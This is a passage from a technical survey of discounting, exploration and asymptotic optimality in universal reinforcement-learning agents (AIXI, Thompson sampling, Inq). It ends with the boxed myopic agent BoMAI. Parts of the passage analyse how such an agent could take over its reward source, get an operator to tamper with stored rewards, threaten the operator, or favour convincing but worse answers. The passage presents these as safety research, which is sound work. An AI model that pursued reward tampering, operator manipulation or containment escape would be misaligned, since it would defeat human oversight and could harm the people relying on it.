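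In the two-armed example, the comparison policy tries the unknown arm once, which loses nothing if the arm is good and (1 − γ)s if it is bad. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.05, the bound on the Bayesian agent's shortfall in the good case is 0.95 at γ = 0.9. An agent that never tries the arm has a shortfall of 0.5, which is within the bound. At γ = 0.999 the bound is 0.0095, so the agent has to try the arm.

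The second half, which depends on the horizon, shows that ergodic processes have self-optimising policies. At step k, Hutter's policy ignores everything it has seen, acts at random for Δ steps, and estimates the transition probabilities from what happens. It then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were correct. The errors in the estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√Δ, so Δ has to grow without limit. The loss from the random steps is at most their share of the remaining weight. When the ratio of successive weights tends to 1, this share tends to 0 for any fixed Δ, and also if Δ grows slowly enough.

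Hutter also proved a version without discounting for an agent whose lifetime of m steps is fixed in advance. Exploring for about m^(2/3) steps leaves an average loss per step of order m^(−1/3). For a lifetime of a million steps, that is about 10,000 steps of exploration, or 1% of the total. But the constants can be large. In a process with ten states and two actions, where only one sequence of nine moves reaches a certain state, random actions get there on one attempt in 512.

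### What a fixed horizon breaks

With a geometric discount γ, Δ steps of exploration use up a share 1 − γ^Δ of the remaining weight at every age. For γ = 0.99, 100 steps use up 63%. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the same 100 steps use up 50% at age 100 but only 1% at age 10,000. The geometric agent can't let Δ grow, because exploration would then use up nearly all of its value, and it can't keep Δ fixed without leaving errors in its estimates.

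In this bandit, no cleverer policy avoids the problem. Suppose an agent with a factor of 0.9 has never tried the unknown arm, s is 0.5, and a replacement policy tries the arm at the current step with probability q. The policy loses 0.05q in expectation if the arm is bad and at least 0.05(1 − q) if it is good. The larger of these losses is always at least 0.025, however old the agent is, so from this history no policy's value converges to the optimum in both cases. The theorem's condition therefore fails for this history, which is the one the Bayesian agent produces.

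Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of time, because a discounting Bayesian agent has to start exploiting what it knows as soon as possible. They add that in a bandit, a sufficiently biased prior can keep such an agent on any arm whose expected reward is above zero. A notable exception they give is ergodic processes with an unbounded effective horizon, where the agent's value converges to the optimum.

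Some policies are still asymptotically optimal under a fixed horizon. The policy that tries the unknown arm once, at the first step, is optimal from the second step on in both cases. For noisy arms, an agent could pull a random arm with probability 1/t at step t and otherwise pull the arm with the highest average reward so far. It would sample every arm infinitely often, and its discounted value would still converge to the optimum because random pulls become rare. A designer could therefore keep the short horizon and add a rule for exploration. This works in bandits because the best arm is also the best choice for a single step. Where the best policy needs a long setup, an agent with a low discount factor won't choose it, even after learning everything about the environment.

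In Hutter's theorem, the value at step k is discounted and counts only rewards from step k onwards, so for large k it excludes the rewards lost to early exploration. Self-optimisation is therefore a long-run standard, and the agent that ignores the unknown arm fails to meet it while maximising its own expected discounted reward. As with turning down a long setup, ignoring the arm can be a mistake only if γ is lower than the agent's real chance of surviving each step.

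The condition that restores learning also makes the slow takeover from the first section worthwhile again. Hutter's proof requires that, for any fixed number of steps, the share of the remaining discount weight beyond them tends to 1 over time, so that exploring for that long gives up almost none of the remaining value. That share is also the value of the takeover, so any discount that satisfies his condition eventually makes the takeover better than working, if it is still available.

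## An unlockable reward in the class of all computable environments

Hutter's self-optimising theorem supports a growing horizon, but only for ergodic processes, in which an agent can always return to any state. A universal agent plans over every computable environment, and in many of these it cannot always return. In this larger class, an agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age cannot achieve even a weak form of optimality, and a stronger form has been proved only for agents whose horizon stays bounded.

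### Two standards of eventual success

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter defined two standards. Write V(t) for the value of the agent's policy from the history it has reached at step t, and V*(t) for the best value any policy could achieve from that same history in the true environment. Both use the agent's own discount. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every one of them,

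V*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap tends to zero:

(1/n) · Σₜ₌₁ⁿ [V*(t) − V(t)] → 0 as n → ∞.

A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of steps they take up tends to zero. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two arms that give rewards of 0 and 1. An agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm otherwise. By step one million it has made 20 bad pulls, so the average gap between its value and the optimal value is close to zero. But at each bad pull its value under a geometric discount is at least 1 − γ below optimal, so it is not strongly optimal.

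Both standards apply only to histories that the agent's own actions produce, whereas the self-optimising property requires convergence on every history. The agent that tried the unknown arm at its first step could therefore be strongly optimal in a class that has no self-optimising policy.

### The up-or-down environment

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. They define a policy as a fixed rule that maps each history to one action.

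The proof starts from an environment with two actions and no observations. Up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the best policy always plays up and has value 1/2. Suppose some policy is strongly optimal. Consider a block of consecutive downs that holds just over a quarter of the remaining discount weight, which is 29 steps for a discount factor of 0.99. At the start of such a block the policy's value is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the best. Strong optimality therefore allows only finitely many of these blocks, so after some step T the policy never completes another, though it may still play down for shorter stretches.

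Consider a second environment that is identical to the first until T. After T, up still pays 1/2 and down still pays 0, but an agent that plays down through a whole block unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. The policy receives the same rewards as before, so it takes the same actions, never completes a block, and never has a value above 1/2. An agent that played down throughout would have a value of at least 3/4, because the rewards of 1 start before a quarter of the discount weight has passed. The gap is at least 1/4 at every step after T, so the policy isn't strongly optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption.

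The unlockable reward is a setup task whose rules the agent doesn't know. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent must take 28 unrewarded steps before it receives 1 per step. It would do this if it knew the rules, since it accepts setups of up to 68 steps when the alternative yields 0.5 per step, but it fails because it stops exploring. A longer horizon doesn't help because the setup grows with the horizon, reaching 288 steps at a discount factor of 0.999.

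### When the horizon grows in proportion to age

Weak optimality allows the agent to search for such a reward infinitely often, as long as the searches take up a vanishing share of its life. Whether this is possible depends on how the length of a search compares with the agent's age. The table gives the number of steps that hold a quarter of the remaining weight and, in brackets, that number as a share of the agent's age.

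| Weights | At age 10,000 | At age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.99 | 29 (0.3%) | 29 (0.003%) |
| e^(−√k)/√k | about 58 (0.6%) | about 575 (0.06%) |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 3,334 (33%) | 333,334 (33%) |

For the weights 1/(k(k+1)), Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal. In the first environment, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4. Suppose a policy infinitely often plays down from some step t through step 2t. During the first half of each such block, its value is more than 1/16 below the best. The average gap over all steps up to the end of the block is then more than 1/64, so it doesn't converge to zero, as weak optimality requires. A weakly optimal policy can therefore complete only finitely many of these blocks. In a second environment, completing any block that starts after the policy's last one unlocks a reward of 1. Playing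 down from then on is worth at least 5/8, but the policy's value stays at 1/2 or below.

The reward may become available at any time, so the agent has to keep searching for it, and each search has to last as long as the agent's horizon. If the horizon is a fixed fraction of the agent's age, so is the length of each search. Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to extend to any computable discount whose horizon exceeds some fixed fraction of the agent's age infinitely often. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives sublinear growth of the horizon, slower than the agent's age, as a necessary condition for weak optimality.

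The weights 1/(k(k+1)) satisfy the condition of Hutter's theorem for ergodic processes. For those processes, the agent's exploration can lengthen arbitrarily slowly, but here it has to keep pace with the horizon.

### Geometric weights and incomputable agents

For any computable policy, whatever its horizon, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which it never receives any reward. The environment runs a copy of the policy at every step, gives a reward of 0 for the action the copy chooses, and gives 1 for any other. The policy therefore always receives 0, while the optimal value is 1, even if the agent cares only about the current step. Lattimore and Hutter do not find the result too worrying, because it involves a single environment about as complex as the policy, and the world is not usually an adversary. They concede that an environment that is itself a learning agent could lead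 to a complexity arms race.

For geometric discounting, they did find an incomputable policy that is weakly optimal. It acts optimally for the first environment consistent with its history in a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step t, it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/t, choosing every action by a coin flip for log t steps.

The bursts are rare enough to barely reduce average reward, taking up about 95 of the first million steps in expectation. Their length grows without bound, so they eventually cover the whole effective horizon of a geometric agent. If the agent's current model leads to clearly worse behaviour than the best policy, following the best policy for one effective horizon of h steps would produce a reward or observation that is impossible under the model. The coin flips reproduce those h actions with probability 2⁻ʰ, regardless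 of the agent's age, so over infinitely many bursts the agent eventually discovers its mistake.

Unlocking the reward may take a very long time. A run of 29 downs takes about a billion coin flips on average. The bursts of coin flips are so rare that an agent relying on them alone would reach a billion flips only at a step whose number has about 20,000 digits.

Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age. Lattimore's later agent BayesExp replaces the coin flips with phases in which it tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, and it is weakly optimal in stochastic environments too. According to Leike and colleagues, its weak optimality requires the effective horizon to grow sublinearly. BayesExp itself is probably not limit computable, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* constructs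 a close approximation that is both weakly optimal and limit computable. An agent is limit computable if a program can output guesses at its next action that eventually settle on the right one, although no one can tell when they have settled.

### Why Bayesian agents stop looking

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in the class of computable stochastic environments. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) proved that it is not, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any static prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013) returned to the problem for computable horizons, which exclude Hutter's preferred universal discount.

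In the up-or-down environment, a Bayesian agent can need a fairly high probability of success before exploring is worthwhile. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the hypothesis that a block of downs holding a quarter of its weight would unlock the reward of 1. If the hypothesis is false, testing it lowers the agent's value by 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. If it is true, testing it raises the agent's value by 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. The test is worthwhile only if p/4 is greater than (1 − p)/8, which means p must exceed 1/3.

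For the unknown arm in the previous section, the threshold fell towards zero as the discount factor rose, because the test took only one pull. Here the test gets longer as the horizon does, so the threshold stays at about a third for any discount factor close to 1. An agent that assigns all such hidden rewards a total probability below this threshold never looks for one.

The agent's prior can make matters much worse. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal computer, because program lengths do. Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy, some universal computer makes AIXI follow it almost regardless of how good it is. The resulting "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. An agent that follows the policy never sees what happens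 when it deviates, so its belief in this environment stays at 1/(1 + ε), where the small number ε sets how dogmatic the prior is. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that deviating would end all reward, and it keeps to the policy whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from it.

For example, a policy that correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence earns an average reward of 1/3. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior keeps following this policy, even though random guessing would earn more. The computer that produces the prior doesn't look very strange when judged by program length, since any program for an ordinary universal computer needs at most 7 extra bits to run on it when ε is 0.01.

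A hard cutoff creates a different weakness. If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter can choose a computer that combines the agent's first m actions with m random bits, so that the actions don't affect what the agent expects to see. Every policy is then optimal. This adds m bits to the program length, so a shorter lifetime requires a less unnatural computer. The trick stops working if the designer extends the agent's lifetime and keeps the same computer.

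### Agents that choose at random

Thompson sampling, a method from the bandit literature, explores without computing whether exploration is worthwhile. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between V* and V tends to zero in every environment of a countable class.

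*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains the idea behind the proof. If the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than the true one gives, following the best policy for that environment exposes the error. Environments that predict too little reward become less plausible when the agent follows other policies and earns more than they predict. The agent ends up drawing environments whose best policies are close to optimal in the true one.

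The theorem puts no condition on how the horizon grows, so it also covers the weights 1/(k(k+1)), for which Lattimore and Hutter had ruled out weak optimality. The two results are compatible because optimality in mean allows long searches that lose reward, as long as they become improbable. For example, an agent in the up-or-down environment could begin a search at step 2ⁱ with probability 1/i and continue it for another 2ⁱ steps. Around step one million, the probability that it is searching is about 5%, and this probability falls to zero. But the sum of 1/i is infinite, so the agent almost surely makes infinitely many searches. By the end of each one, the search has taken up half of the agent's life, so its average gap keeps rising back above a fixed amount.

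Leike and colleagues also showed that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, even with geometric discounting. In their example, the agent occasionally draws an environment in which two special moves in a row lead to a better reward. After the first move, the best action in the true environment is to turn back, but the agent has committed to its plan and makes the second move too. This happens infinitely often, and each time the agent's value after the first move is at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the best possible, or 0.045 for a discount factor γ of 0.9. Whether any randomising policy could be strongly optimal remained open.

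*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) answers this question for agents with a bounded horizon. An agent's horizon is bounded if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps m such that Γₜ₊ₘ/Γₜ ≤ ε at every age t, a condition that geometric weights satisfy.

Their agent, Inq, normally maximises expected discounted reward under its current beliefs, as AIXI does. It also considers "expeditions" of every length m, which are m-step plans that maximise expected information gain. Information gain measures how far the agent's beliefs move. This way of exploring goes back to *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011), which describes an agent that pursues knowledge instead of reward. At each step, Inq takes the next action of an m-step expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a maximum of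 1/(m²(m+1)). Because it chooses afresh at every step, it completes an m-step expedition only if it happens to choose it m times.

Inq's prior has finite entropy, so Inq can gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of exploring tends to zero. Since that probability is proportional to the expected gain, the gain from every expedition, even the most informative, must also tend to zero. Inq can therefore predict the next m steps correctly for any course of action, even one it doesn't take. Because the horizon is bounded, a single m covers all but a share ε of the discount weight at every age, so accurate predictions for m steps are enough to choose a nearly optimal action.

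### How Inq escapes the impossibility proof

The 2011 proof depends on the policy being deterministic. In a deterministic environment, such a policy's value is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, so if it is about to play 29 downs in a row, its value has already fallen by 1/8. A randomising policy's value is an average over choices it hasn't made yet. It can play 29 downs in a row by chance while its value stays nearly 1/2 throughout, because at each point it will probably play up next.

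A simple policy is strongly optimal in the up-or-down environments for a discount factor of 0.99. At step t, it plays down with probability t^(−1/29) and up otherwise, and if the reward of 1 ever appears, it plays down forever. A given block of 29 steps is all downs with a probability of about 1/t, and these probabilities have an infinite sum over successive blocks, so the agent almost surely completes a block after any date T and finds the reward if there is one. If there isn't, the probability of playing down still tends to zero, and so does the gap. Convergence is extremely slow, however. Without a reward, the policy still plays down 62% of the time at step one million and 10% of the time at step 10²⁹.

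Random actions work here because the agent knows what kind of reward to look for. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that simple strategies like this are optimal only in much more restricted classes, and that strategies based on information gain are among the few known methods for general environments. Inq is also slow. It gives each step of a 29-step expedition a probability of at most 1 in 25,230. If no other expedition called for the same actions, Inq would complete all 29 steps less than once in 10¹²⁷ attempts. Other expeditions may call for the same actions, which would improve the odds.

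Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Inq in simulated grids in which one cell dispenses rewards. It did about as well as BayesExp in both 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids. It also did about as well as Thompson sampling in the smaller grid, and beat it in the larger one. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99 but planned only six steps ahead, so the experiment is weak evidence about long expeditions.

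They suspected that Inq would fail with an unbounded horizon. Its predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps, but a growing horizon requires accuracy over more and more steps and may grow faster than Inq can learn. They suspected, more tentatively, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Even with a bounded horizon, Inq is not computable, and they note that a small change to Lattimore and Hutter's argument rules out computable randomising policies as well.

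| Guarantee | Source | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, by a deterministic policy | Lattimore and Hutter | Impossible for every computable discount |
| Weak, by a list of models and random bursts | Lattimore and Hutter | Geometric discounting |
| Weak, by BayesExp | Leike and colleagues | Grows more slowly than age |
| In mean, by Thompson sampling | Leike and colleagues | None |
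| Strong, by Inq | Cohen and colleagues | Bounded |
| Self-optimising, by a Bayesian agent in ergodic processes | Hutter | Grows without limit |

The conditions for Inq and for Hutter's theorem exclude each other, so no discount function gives an agent both guarantees.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. They prove that if each agent's class of hypotheses contains the truth, the agents converge to a state in which each one's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs. This standard is less demanding than asymptotic optimality, because the Bayesian agent that never tries the unknown arm also responds optimally to its beliefs.

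### What an optimal agent can still lose

A bounded horizon makes these standards easier to meet partly because it lowers them. In the experiment by Lamont and colleagues, the agent with a discount factor of 0.3 never walked the six-step path to the reward of 1,000. Not walking it was optimal under the agent's own discount, so the agent counts as strongly asymptotically optimal in that environment, despite all the reward it loses in the long run.

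Leike and colleagues gave conditions under which this can't happen. They measure regret, the total undiscounted reward an agent loses over its first m steps compared with the best policy for those steps. They proved that for any agent that is optimal in mean, regret divided by m tends to zero under two conditions. First, the discount weights must be positive and decreasing, with a horizon that grows sublinearly. Second, the environment must be recoverable, meaning that the best discounted value available at step t after following any other policy gets arbitrarily close, as t grows, to the value available after following the discount-optimal policy.

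Geometric weights meet the first condition, but the path violates the second, recoverability. On a scale where 1,000 counts as 1, an agent with a factor of 0.3 has a best value of 0.004 at the start of the path and about 0.70 one step before the payoff. A policy that has walked the path therefore has a value about 0.70 higher than the optimal policy, which is still at the start, and this difference is the same at every age. A higher factor wouldn't make the task recoverable, although an agent with a factor of 0.99 would walk the path anyway. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee here, and whether the agent loses reward depends on its discount factor.

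The guarantee does apply if the horizon grows without limit but more slowly than age. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights e^(−√k)/√k. With these, any finite process in which the agent can always get from one relevant state to another is recoverable, because being a few steps behind matters less and less as the horizon grows. The agent can therefore eventually take on repeated setups of any length, but the horizon's slow growth delays them. If routine work gives a reward of 0.5, an agent with these weights prefers a 100-step setup to doing routine work forever from an age of about 5,150, and a million-step setup from an age of about 520 billion. The 50-step takeover from the first section becomes worthwhile at an age of about 1,280. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the ages for the 100-step and million-step setups are just over 100 and just over a million.

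Another problem remains under every discount, because V* is measured from wherever the agent has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal even though it destroys itself at the first step and receives 0 reward forever after.

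The standards can even push an agent towards such states. Leike and colleagues note that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since it might contain hidden treasure. Leike and Hutter similarly object that BayesExp has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. A Bayesian agent that stops exploring to avoid a possible trap may be acting sensibly, although it meets neither of Lattimore and Hutter's standards.

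## Boxed Myopic AI, a universal agent that plans one episode at a time

Inq has to explore possible traps, and nothing in its design would stop it from seizing its own reward if it could do so quickly. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a universal agent whose horizon is bounded for safety. It counts only the rewards of the current episode, a human does its exploring, and it runs on a computer in a sealed room. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) refined BoMAI's prior and added variants. They call the agent "unambitious" because, once it understands its situation, it gains no reward by changing the world outside the room.

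### How BoMAI plans and explores

Each episode lasts m steps. At every step BoMAI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Like AIXI, it starts with a large class of possible environments, here called world-models, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At the start of an episode it picks the most probable model and follows the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards up to the end of the episode, giving later rewards zero weight.

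Because the cutoff stays fixed during an episode, BoMAI keeps to its plans within that episode, as an agent with a fixed lifetime does.

Planning under one model removes most of the reason to experiment. Suppose the unknown arm is good with probability 5%, and "good" and "bad" are separate world-models. BoMAI plans under the more probable model, "bad", so it doesn't pull the arm, however long the episode is. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.99 averages over both models and would pull it.

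BoMAI learns about such options from a human mentor, who sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. The probability of handing over an episode is

min{1, η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant that the designer sets. Inq explores on the same principle, but here the information comes from an episode that the mentor runs, and it concerns both the world and the mentor's policy, which BoMAI doesn't know at first. If BoMAI were certain that the mentor would pull the unknown arm, the expected gain would be 0.199 nats (the natural unit of information). With η = 1, BoMAI would then hand over each episode with a probability of about 20% until the mentor had tried the arm. If it instead became certain that the mentor would never pull the arm, the gain would be zero and it would stop asking.

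### The capability theorem

The first result limits how often BoMAI hands an episode to the mentor. If pᵢ is the probability of handing over episode i, the expected value of p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + … is finite. On average, BoMAI gains at least pᵢ times as much information in episode i as it would gain from the mentor. Since pᵢ is at most η times the information it would gain from the mentor, its average gain is at least pᵢ²/η. As with Inq, the total amount to learn is finite, so the squares must have a finite sum.

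The mentor may still be busy for a long time. For example, probabilities of i^(−0.6) satisfy the theorem, and with them the mentor would control about 600 of the first million episodes. The explicit bound on the sum is η times the prior's entropy, divided by the joint prior weight of the true environment and the true mentor policy. With η = 1, an entropy of 100 nats and a joint weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 10³².

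The main capability result compares BoMAI with its mentor. Write V for expected reward over episode i, given everything that has happened before it. Then, with probability 1,

lim inf (V(BoMAI) − V(mentor)) ≥ 0 as i → ∞.

So for any margin ε, BoMAI falls more than ε short of the mentor in only finitely many episodes.

The proof relies on BoMAI's model eventually predicting correctly both what happens when BoMAI follows its own plan and what would happen if the mentor took over. If the second prediction stayed wrong, the expected information gain would stay high and BoMAI would keep calling the mentor. BoMAI's plan is the best one under its model, so under that model it is at least as good as the mentor's policy. Since both predictions become accurate, the plan is also at least as good in reality in the limit.

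Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence. The result assumes that the prior gives some weight to both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. To satisfy this assumption, BoMAI has to consider models of the entire world, which makes the design, in their words, "not remotely tractable".

### The sealed room

A human operator, who is not the mentor, sits in the room with the computer. BoMAI acts by displaying short texts on a screen, and the operator types a short reply and gives a reward. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI then receives a reward of 0 and an empty observation for every remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if the operator hasn't already done so, and the next one starts only when an operator locks the door again.

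Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) sketched such a room in an appendix to the preprint, and thought a nation or a large company could afford it. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box inside a Faraday cage. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either near-vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus.

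The room removes the incentive for quick schemes, which a short horizon alone does not. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, ordinary work earns 0.5 per step, and taking over the reward source requires five steps. With an internet connection, the takeover would earn 95 and working would earn 50. In the room, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left. If the operator leaves after step 5, BoMAI earns at most 5. Whatever the operator then does outside comes too late to change that, so BoMAI gains nothing from an outside scheme of any length.

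The physical argument isn't enough, however, because BoMAI acts on its model of the world, and that model may be wrong. Rewards are stored in computer memory, which someone can alter. One model may treat the reward as what the operator gives, and another as whatever the memory contains in the end. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the history equally well. Under the second model, BoMAI would gain by persuading the operator to start an outside process that later changes the stored number.

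### Penalising models that track the outside world

To make the second kind of model less probable, Cohen and colleagues limit how much memory a world-model can use during an episode. Each model is a program with an unlimited memory tape and a second tape of ℓ cells. During an episode, it can move only along the second tape. Between episodes, it can use both tapes but can't output anything.

A model must output an episode's rewards before the episode ends. If those rewards depend on what the operator does after leaving, the model has to simulate the outside world during the episode, on the limited tape. If the rewards depend only on the room, the model can wait until after the episode to simulate the outside world. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a constant β, between 0 and 1, for every cell of the limited tape. With β = 0.01, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 10²⁰.

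A world-model is benign if the reward it predicts matches a feature of the real world that the episode's actions can't influence through the outside world. The safety theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, the assumption that every non-benign model that predicts accurately enough from some point on uses more of this limited memory than the true environment does. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI's chosen model is benign in every episode after some point tends to 1 as β tends to 0. When its model is benign, BoMAI has no reason to influence the outside world, because doing so wouldn't raise the reward its model predicts.

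The theorem doesn't specify when this happens, and β would be hard to choose. According to the proof, a 99% guarantee requires the true environment to have 100 times the combined prior weight of all models that use more memory, but nobody knows the true environment. A smaller β also lowers the true environment's weight relative to models that use less memory, which can greatly increase the bound on how often BoMAI needs its mentor. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the early period. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

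The evidence for the assumption is thin. For each of ten simulated control tasks, Cohen and colleagues recorded the smallest neural network used by an agent that performed above the median. Its widest layer had 8 units for a pendulum described by three numbers and 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24, but only 400 for another walking task also described by 24 numbers. These networks also belonged to agents that performed the tasks, whereas the assumption is about models that predict them. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that their evidence was conclusive.

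Wei Dai won a $120 prize for raising a different concern in the online discussion listed in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. A program that simulates aliens who predict accurately might have a short description, so it could become the most probable model without describing the room.

An unambitious agent is also indifferent to damage outside its box, so BoMAI could threaten the operator with such damage unless it receives a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this a serious concern but not an extremely dangerous one, because BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

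### What a single episode leaves out

BoMAI gives no weight to results that arrive after the door opens, so it has no reason of its own to start a project that depends on them. It can't look anything up or run experiments outside the box. Operators may bring new data into later episodes, but BoMAI has no incentive to request data that will help only in those episodes.

BoMAI also never gives up reward in the current episode to earn more in later ones. Suppose it normally earns a reward of 0.5 per step in 100-step episodes. It could spend 60 steps without reward preparing a table of the operator's data, and then earn 1 per step until the end of the next episode, when the table goes out of date. Preparing the table would earn 40 in the current episode, while ordinary work would earn 50, so BoMAI doesn't prepare it. A mentor who made a new table whenever the old one expired would earn 40 and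 100 in alternate episodes, an average of 70. As the mentor's episodes become rare, BoMAI's average falls to 50.

The capability theorem still holds in this example because it compares BoMAI with the mentor over one episode, starting from BoMAI's current situation, where the mentor would earn only 40. "Human-level" therefore means at least as good as a human who takes over for one episode, which can be well below what the same human would achieve over several.

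### A request for a cancer treatment

Suppose the operator brings in data on a cancer that existing drugs don't cure and asks BoMAI for a treatment. A clinical trial would take five years, and the operator has to leave the room to start it. BoMAI can therefore only propose a treatment and argue for it, and the operator has to reward the proposal without knowing whether it works.

Suppose BoMAI's model contains two candidate drugs. One has a 60% chance of working, but the argument for it is hard to follow and the operator would rate it 0.5. The other has a 10% chance, but its explanation is neat and the operator would rate it 0.9. BoMAI proposes the second. Even if its model is right about both drugs, their chances of working affect its choice only if they affect the operator's rating. As Cohen and colleagues put it, BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and correctness matters only as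 far as the operator can recognise it.

Promising BoMAI a bonus if the trial succeeds wouldn't help, because the bonus would arrive in a later episode, and BoMAI gives later episodes no weight. The operator could instead immediately give each proposal a reward equal to its estimated chance of success. If the estimates were perfect, the rewards would be 0.6 and 0.1, and BoMAI would propose the better drug.

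Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty in a comment on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*. He argued that a myopic system designing a nanosystem would still have to produce something "whose current execution has distant good consequences", even if its parts were labelled myopic. In the cancer case, BoMAI's model would have to predict the drug's effects years ahead. The design allows this because the horizon limits which rewards count, not what the model can represent. Those predictions would then have to affect the agent's choices through the operator's judgement.

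### How much the replies recover

Cohen and colleagues say that the operator is there to widen the range of tasks, not as a safety measure. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks, but a person can also judge whether an argument is good or a research agenda is promising. BoMAI can therefore write plans for long projects, though people still have to carry them out. If a trial gives a surprising result, BoMAI can respond only after someone starts a new episode and types the result in. It then looks for the answer that will earn the most reward in that episode, whatever it recommended before. Whether a chain of such episodes could complete a long project is a separate question.

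The BoMAI paper proposes using later episodes to deal with convincing but wrong answers. When a team discovers that a proposal was faulty, it knows more about the problem and can judge the next one better. It can also start a new episode and ask BoMAI for the best argument that the next proposal will fail. The paper argues that, because BoMAI isn't seeking power, people can keep adjusting the procedure until it works.

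How much this helps depends on whether true criticisms are more convincing than false ones. Suppose two out of ten proposals are good. If criticism leads the team to reject 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones, 47% of the surviving proposals are good. If it leads the team to reject 80% of both, the share stays at 20%. BoMAI has an incentive to make its criticism convincing whether or not it is true, so the team may need more episodes to criticise the criticism. Someone also has to discover the first fault, and with a cancer drug that may happen only after patients have taken it.

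In a 2021 variant, the criticism takes place within one episode. Two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the operator chooses between them. Both agents lose if the door opens early. The hope is that false arguments are harder to defend against a capable opponent, but the operator still has to choose before any outside result is known.

Cohen and colleagues also expect BoMAI's reward to be "vastly superhuman", because no human comes close to learning everything their observations could teach them. Given enough relevant data, they say, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking cancer research even if its mentor were poor at the subject. They present this as speculation, and the theorem guarantees only that BoMAI's reward reaches the mentor's level. The guarantee of accurate prediction covers only BoMAI's own policy and the mentor's, so the model may be wrong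 about a drug that neither would ever propose. A far higher reward could come from better persuasion as well as from better drugs.

The 2021 paper's other variant addresses this most directly, by replacing the operator's reward with a score for prediction. At the end of an episode, the operator gives a probability for some future event. The agent maximizes the expected logarithm of the probability the operator assigned to the outcome that occurs. To estimate that outcome, it predicts how a record of resolved events will continue, and it treats the record as unaffected by its actions.

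If the agent assigns a drug a 60% chance of passing its trial, its expected score is −0.67 when the operator says 60% and −0.98 when the operator says 90%. Overselling the drug therefore lowers its expected score now, even though the trial ends years later. This recovers some long-run judgement without giving the agent an incentive to bring about a particular result. But the agent can learn little about five-year trials from the log until some have finished, and Cohen and colleagues prove no theorem about this variant. They add that the variant still needs the box, since otherwise the agent could gain by replacing the operator with a better predictor.

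### Compared with agents whose horizon grows

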